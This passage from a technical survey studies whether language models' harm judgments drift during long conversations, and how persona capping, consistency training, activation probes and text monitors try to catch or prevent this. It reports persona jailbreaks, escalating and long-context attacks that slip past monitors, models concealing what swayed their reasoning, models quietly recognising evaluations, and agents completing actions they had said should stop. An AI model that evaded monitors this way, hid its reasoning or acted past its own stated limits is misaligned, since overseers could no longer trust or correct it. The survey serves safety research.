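The stricter filter more than halved the successful attacks but blocked many ordinary exam questions. Changing η by one thousandth had this effect, which suggests that many questions scored just below the threshold. Hu and colleagues attribute the blocking to the questions being unfamiliar and lacking context. The stricter filter did much less damage on a test of multi-turn conversation, where it lowered Llama's score from 7.96 to 7.42 out of 10.

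The method holds a boundary fixed in the space of dialogue states, and this boundary doesn't depend on the assistant's activations or judgments. The state could still drift if tone or length affected how the network updates it. The reported tests count only attacks, correct answers and refusals, so they don't measure such drift directly.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the idea inside the model, using classifiers of the activations to mark out safe regions and adjusting the activations to keep them there. Replacing its curved boundaries with linear probes roughly tripled the rate of harmful output in one test, so a single harm direction may describe the boundary poorly. Steady readings from the same classifiers would be weak evidence that the model's judgment is steady, because the method adjusts the activations so that those classifiers label them safe.

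### Holding the persona in place

If conversations change a model's judgments partly by changing which character it plays, holding the character steady might also hold its standard of harm steady. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the character steady using the direction mentioned earlier, which tracks how closely a character resembles the trained assistant. They found this direction by recording a model's activations in its usual role and in hundreds of others, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and taking the difference between the two averages.

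Their method, *activation capping*, changes the activations as the model runs and needs no further training. If v is the direction, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest value allowed, the rule is

a ← a − v · min(a · v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 4. If the activations score 1 along v, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and brings the score up to 4. If they score 6, the minimum is 0, so the rule leaves them unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ near the assistant's typical score and applied the rule at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

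Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts that tell the model to play a character willing to help. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, so many would still work with it. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, though none of these tests measures refusals of harmless requests. Lu and colleagues also replayed several long conversations with capping, keeping the user messages the same. In one, the original Llama had encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from the world, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested talking to other people.

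These results concern replies, and the axis doesn't measure harm. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Practical how-to questions also tend to keep a model close to its assistant role. An escalating conversation of such questions might therefore never bring the score down to the cap, and the model could keep helping.

The score also moves differently from a running baseline. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on the current message than on its position a turn earlier, although the earlier conversation also shapes that message.

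Lu and colleagues saw only slight drift in coding conversations of up to 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined much longer coding sessions with 23 frontier models and found substantial persona drift in some of them. Compacting the earlier context did not reliably reset the drift. A corrective measure called an anchor restored the usual assistant manner in every model, but it seemed to act more as a general reset than as a correction of drift. The cap may also need adjusting for each language, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that values of τ set in English do not transfer.

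### Training the verdict itself

A developer who wants a model to judge harm steadily could make the verdict the target of training. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) offer a method for this in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. It matches how often a model shows one chosen behaviour and does not constrain the rest of the response. However, they tested it on multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer.

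For harm, the chosen behaviour could be calling a request harmful. The model would answer many times after the full conversation and many times after a restatement of the facts. Let p be the share of "harmful" verdicts after the conversation and q the share after the restatement. For each response to the conversation, let T be 1 if the verdict is "harmful" and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

reward = −(p − q)(T − p)

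Suppose p is 0.2 and q is 0.9. A "harmful" verdict gets a reward of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and a "harmless" one gets 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.14, so training raises p toward q. When p equals q, the reward is zero and no longer changes p. If the restatement should lower the harm rating, as with the lost key ring, q is low and the same formula lowers p.

The freedom in the rest of the response matters because a model's written reasoning may reveal what influenced it. BCT trains the model to reproduce a whole answer that never mentions the hint. Imran and colleagues found that after this training, the model mentioned the hint much less often in cases where the hint still swayed it. The equivalent in a long conversation would be a model that still relaxes its standard over time but no longer refers to the earlier turns in its reasoning. Rate matching mostly avoided this drop in mentions on hints the model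 hadn't been trained on, and it reduced the influence of those hints at least as well as BCT did.

BCT also made GPT-OSS-20B significantly more likely to follow the only hint that extended over several turns, although it reduced the influence of the single-message hint used in training. This is one result from one model, but it suggests that training on single messages may not carry over to conversations.

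Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, where BCT needed about 2,000, but it required 256 sampled answers per question, so it takes a lot of compute for long conversations. Its reward would have to cover the model's reply as well as its verdict, because otherwise a model could learn to give a perfectly steady verdict and still help with a harmful request. In the computer tasks studied by Zhou and colleagues, models often completed actions that they had said should stop.

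## How could one verify that a harm judgment is anchored?

A model that has learned to give steady verdicts may still relax its standard somewhere the training didn't measure. To test for this, a laboratory could take new requests of known severity, put each at the end of several different conversations, and check whether the model's judgment of it changes. Working out what changed is harder, because a verdict can stay the same when two changes cancel out.

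### The same requests after different histories

As in the experiment proposed earlier for internal harm scores, each target request has to make sense by itself. The targets should run from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with most of them near the middle, where verdicts moved most in Sid-Ali's experiment. Each target then appears in five settings:

| History | What comes before the target | Why include it |
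|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Gives the reference judgment |
| Neutral | Ordinary requests on unrelated topics | Shows the effect of length |
| Mild | Slightly improper requests | Contrast would make a worse target look worse still |
| Severe | Clearly harmful requests | Contrast would make the target look milder |
| Escalating | Requests that climb from harmless to severe | Shows whether a gradual approach matters |

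The last four should match in length and style. The laboratory can also reverse the escalating history, which changes only the order of the requests. In the toy model of a running baseline, eight requests that climb from severity 1 to 8 leave the baseline at about 7, so a fully relative judge gives a target of severity 6 a perceived harm of −1 and accepts it. When the same eight requests run in reverse, the baseline falls to about 2, so the target scores 4 and the judge refuses it.

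Each history also needs replies from the model. If the severe requests are followed by refusals in one version and short agreements in another, the laboratory can separate the effect of the requests from the effect of the model's past answers, which Sid-Ali's experiment could not do.

A user who has just made several harmful requests has given the model a good reason for suspicion, so a harsher judgment of the next request isn't necessarily drift. The laboratory can avoid this problem by presenting the requests as messages from unrelated people and asking the model to rate each one. The earlier requests are then irrelevant to the later ones, so any shift in the ratings is drift. But models often judge a quoted request differently from one they have to answer, so the test also needs a version in which a single user makes all the requests. In that version, only a shift toward leniency would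 clearly be drift.

The laboratory should decide in advance how large a shift it would tolerate, because failing to detect a shift doesn't show that there is none. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and the model calls about half the borderline targets harmful. The margin of error on the difference between two histories is roughly 1.96 × √(0.5/n), where n is the number of independent answers after each history. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 answers per history. Asking about ten targets 77 times each wouldn't be enough, because the ten may share some quirk.

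### Pairs in which a fact changes

As with the restatement test, the laboratory also needs control pairs to catch a model that ignores every history. The two histories in each pair differ only in a fact that should change the rating.

For example, suppose someone asks how to switch off a carbon monoxide alarm. In one version, the user has already mentioned that a new alarm is working in the same room. In the other, the user has mentioned that the boiler has been giving everyone headaches. If a panel of people rates the harm of answering as 2 out of 10 in the first version and 9 in the second, the model's ratings should also differ by about 7 points, whatever else the conversation contains.

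If the model separates them by 7 points in a short conversation but by only 2 after a long, severe history, it may have lost track of the boiler or stopped giving it enough weight. Asking the model what the user said about the boiler would help show which.

### A common scale for verdicts

Comparing ratings across conversation histories requires *measurement invariance*, which means an instrument works the same way whoever uses it and whatever they measure. A tape measure that stretches on hot days isn't invariant, so lengths taken on hot and cool days aren't comparable.

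Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, checked language models for this with Rasch models, a family of statistical models from psychological and educational testing. Nine language models rated social media comments on ten questions, which ranged from disrespect and insult to violence and genocide. The questions came from a collection of 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had already rated. In the Rasch model, if p_k is the probability that a rater chooses response k, then

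log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here θ_n is the hatefulness of comment n, and δ_i is the difficulty of question i, which is higher for questions that only very hateful comments should satisfy. α_j is rater j's threshold, and τ_k is the extra step needed to move up to response k. Sachdeva and Boudol call α_j the rater's severity, although a rater with a higher value flags less.

To apply this to conversations, a laboratory could treat the same language model after each history as a different rater. With one yes/no question, δ and τ can be set to zero, which leaves

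log-odds of "harmful" = θ_n − α_h − μ_nh

where α_h is the model's threshold after history h. The last term, μ_nh, is any further change that affects only request n after that history. Sachdeva and Boudol use a similar term for particular combinations of question and rater.

In this invented example, the model's threshold is 0 with no history:

| Request | Log-odds, no history | Called harmful | Log-odds, severe history | Called harmful |
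|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 12% | −3 | 5% |
| B | 0 | 50% | −2.5 | 8% |
| C | 1 | 73% | 0 | 50% |
| D | 3 | 95% | 2 | 88% |

The log-odds for A, C and D all fall by 1, so the model's threshold has risen by 1. The log-odds for B fall by 2.5, so B's difficulty, meaning how hard it is to call harmful, has also risen by 1.5 with the history. It would be worth finding out what B has in common with the severe requests.

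The percentages alone would be misleading, because C falls by 23 points and D by only 7 although the history affected both equally. Verdicts near the middle always move most when a threshold shifts, so the larger changes on borderline items in Sid-Ali's study don't by themselves show that history affects those items differently.

The requests that fix the scale are called *anchor items*, and the choice of anchors affects the conclusion. If the laboratory had assumed that B was stable and used it as the only anchor, it would have concluded that the threshold had risen by 2.5 and that A, C and D had each become easier to call harmful. Using several anchors and checking that they move together is safer.

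In the hate speech collection, 70 comments have more than 200 human ratings each, which makes them good candidates for anchors. A laboratory would have to build an equivalent set for requests about weapons, fraud or medicine.

### What the nine models did

Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, so that genocide came first, but didn't vary the conversation history. Most of the models became less likely to choose the more hateful responses. The change was statistically significant for the four least capable of the nine models on a general index. For these four, the odds of moving up to the next response fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84, which is equivalent to raising the threshold by about 0.27 to 0.61 on the scale above. This resembles contrast, although only the order of the questions changed and each comment stayed the same.

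With the comments and questions fixed to the human scale, all nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person, but the difference depended on the question. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers would predict, and were generally less likely to agree that a comment was dehumanising, violent or genocidal. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from the expected pattern. A laboratory that asks only "is this harmful?" could therefore miss changes in how a model judges particular aspects of harm.

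Raters can also agree closely on a scale that doesn't work properly. The models agreed well with one another about violence (0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but they didn't use the five answer options as a steady progression. The scale built from the models' answers ranked comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of 0.916, but spaced the most severe questions much further apart.

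### Ranking, threshold and scale

The Rasch estimate uses only verdicts and, as in the toy model, verdicts alone can't distinguish a raised threshold from requests that all seem milder. So the laboratory also needs a harm score for each target, taken from the model's activations. It can then estimate a *switching point* for each history, which is the harm score at which the model calls a request harmful half the time.

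Suppose five targets have internal scores of 1 to 5 with no history. The table shows some possible results after a severe history.

| Result | Internal scores | Switching point | Targets called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | Fourth and fifth |
| Threshold shift | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.5 | Fifth |
| Scale shift | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.5 | Fifth |
| Scale and threshold shift together | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Fourth and fifth |
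| Ranking change | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 3.5 | Third and fifth |

The scores have the same order in the first four rows, so any AUROC is also the same. When scale and threshold shift together, the verdicts stay the same too, but an external monitor that still used a threshold of 3.5 would miss the fourth target.

A scale can also stretch. To check for this, the laboratory can fit the line s_h = a + b·s₀ across all the targets, where s₀ is a target's score with no history and s_h is its score after history h. If a is below zero and b is 1, every score has dropped by the same amount. If b is above 1, the scores have spread out, as the ratings of money did when Marks and Vollberg's models saw several amounts together.

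All of this depends on the internal score measuring harm, and monitors in use or in development show how difficult that is.

### Monitors on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini's probes with something close to a neutral history. They placed harmful requests about cyberattacks before, after or between large amounts of computer code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text and gave a verdict.

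| Method | Short attacks missed | Long-input attacks missed | Escalating attacks missed | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Windowed probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

An attention probe averages over all the tokens, giving more weight to those it has learned to treat as important. A short request can still have little effect on that average when it sits among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The windowed probe takes the same kind of average over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest, so surrounding code dilutes the request less.

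Training on long inputs almost eliminated misses on them, at 22 times the training cost, but it reduced misses on escalating attacks only from 36 to 29 percent. Length and gradual escalation seem to be different problems, and a laboratory that tested only with neutral filler could wrongly conclude that it had solved both. Error rates at one threshold also can't show whether the attention probe's scores had all fallen together or whether it no longer ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones.

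Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending the model only the cases where the probe's output was uncertain. Sending about 8 percent of cases gave a lower overall error than either method alone. But the uncertain cases are likely to include the borderline ones, where a judge that reads the text may itself be most sensitive to the conversation history.

### Monitors over long sessions

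In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for long sessions in which a model uses software tools. The probe works on a model from their company, Reflection AI, and scores every token using the current activations and a running memory of earlier ones. They divided each session into chunks, such as a request or an action, and trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks.

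With thresholds set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 percent for a text monitor using Kimi K3. The probe raised a false alarm in 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03 percent, though it judged each session as a whole instead of checking every token.

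Probes and text monitors both became less accurate at detection as the preceding context grew. Alfano and colleagues say they can't attribute the decline to length alone, because late chunks differ in content from early ones and only 29 sessions had chunks with 128,000 tokens before them. Placing the same chunk at several depths would remove the difference in content.

The labels are also a problem for anyone using such a probe to check for drift, because a language model supplied them after reading the conversation up to each chunk. If that model's standard relaxed as the conversation went on, the probe would learn the relaxed standard, and the test labels would match it. The model also left a chunk unlabelled if its reasoning didn't lead to a clear answer, so the 93.1 percent excludes many of the cases in which history might matter most.

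### Harmful help and legitimate work

A probe can score well on ordinary tests by recognising dangerous topics. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation. Schwarz trained probes for five models on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the pairs.

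The probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on the broad collections, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. The harmful request still scored higher than its partner in 83 to 93 percent of pairs, but legitimate requests on some topics scored higher than harmful requests on others, so no single threshold separated the two well.

At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones. They blocked at most 1.2 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, a standard test for needless refusals, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem. Other kinds of probe trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21 percent of the legitimate requests, but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones.

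Training directly on matched pairs raised the AUROC to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models tested, so the information was available. But much of it was in the wording, since classifiers that saw only words or letter sequences reached about 0.955 after the same training. Schwarz found no measurable gain from adding activations to these text-only classifiers.

These requests had no conversation before them, but the result matters for the control pairs because a probe that mostly detects the topic would give the question about the alarm the same score whether or not the boiler was faulty. The laboratory should check that its probe separates such pairs before it interprets any other result.

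### Why a steady probe isn't enough

The test uses the same wording for each target after every history. A program that counted alarming words in the target would therefore give it the same score each time, without measuring the model's judgment. A probe that had learned mainly from wording could pass for the same reason.

A probe's scores can also be steady because of how the probe combines tokens. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict, token by token, whether seven models' written reasoning would lead to a harmful final answer. Probes that read only the latest token had an average AUROC of 0.72, and their scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Averaging over tokens raised the AUROC to 0.913, and taking the highest value of each internal feature instead raised it to 0.925.

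A reading from one token may change by chance, at least during written reasoning, while a pooled reading may barely respond to new text. If 900 tokens score 0.8 and the next 100 score 0.1, the average is still 0.73. Chrabąszcz and colleagues note that averages become less responsive as the text grows. To test anchoring, the laboratory should pool only over the target request, because its length is the same after every history.

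Even a good probe can miss harmful answers that follow safe-looking written reasoning. This combination occurred in 3 to 12 percent of cases, depending on the model and test. With false alarms limited to 5 percent, the probes caught about 40 percent of these cases.

### Changing the score to see what follows

A probe shows that information about harm is present in the activations, but the model may not use that information when it judges harm. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the score and observe what the model does.

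Suppose a target scores 4 with no history and 2 after a severe one, and the verdict has changed from harmful to harmless. The laboratory can rerun the severe conversation and restore the score while the model reads the target:

h′ = h + (s₀ − s_h)·w

In this formula, h is the list of activations after the history, w is the harm direction and h′ is the edited list. Here the formula adds 2w. If the verdict returns to harmful, the lower score probably helped cause the change. If the verdict stays the same, either the model's threshold has risen or its verdict doesn't depend on this direction.

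The opposite edit can help decide between these explanations. The laboratory lowers the target's score from 4 to 2 in a conversation with no history. If the model then calls the target harmless, its verdicts depend on the direction, so a raised threshold becomes the more likely explanation for the first result.

Pushing activations far enough in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so the laboratory should compare the effect of such edits with that of random changes of the same size. It should also use the reply-inversion test to check that the edit hasn't merely changed the model's tendency to refuse. It should repeat the edits after each history, because Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction could have the opposite effect after a conversation.

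Causal tests can also reveal a change when both the verdict and the score look steady. Suppose a model calls a target harmful both in a fresh conversation and after a severe history. If lowering the target's score by 1 is enough to flip the verdict in the fresh conversation, but lowering it by 0.3 is enough after the severe history, then the history has made the verdict much easier to flip.

### Turning activations into text

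To use a probe, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. Several newer methods instead produce a description in words, which might reveal an unexpected reason for a changed verdict.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward this kind of work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This change would also make it harder to tell from a model's explanation why it judged a request differently late in a conversation.

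One of the team's methods is the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns a list of activations into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If h is the original list and ĥ the rebuilt one, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces as

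loss = average of [1 − cos(h, ĥ)]

A low loss shows that the description preserved enough to rebuild the activations, but some of its statements may still be false. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), these descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, and their rate doesn't fall with more training. General claims about the theme are right more often than specific ones, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once.

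The descriptions are therefore more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. If descriptions taken after the severe history kept mentioning that the user had already received similar help, the laboratory could remove the earlier agreements from the conversation and see whether the verdict returned to what it was without that history.

The descriptions could also help check the test itself. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model treated a situation as an evaluation without saying so, and supported these findings with other methods. A long run of severe requests followed by a borderline one might easily look like an evaluation to the model. If it looked like one more often than the neutral history did, a steady verdict might show only that the model was being careful.

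An *activation oracle* answers questions about another model's activations, which gives the researcher more control. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training a language model to answer a wide range of such questions. A laboratory could ask the oracle whether the other model judges a request to be harmful, but the oracle is a language model too, and its answer may reflect its own judgment of harm. It would be safer to ask whether the activations indicate a faulty boiler, because the laboratory knows the correct answer.

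A negative answer would still prove little. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes information present in the activations from information an oracle can put into words, and reports that some fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answers also come with no indication of certainty, and cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too general to check.

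Anthropic already builds monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring as a whole. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, and their effectiveness and limits as still poorly understood.
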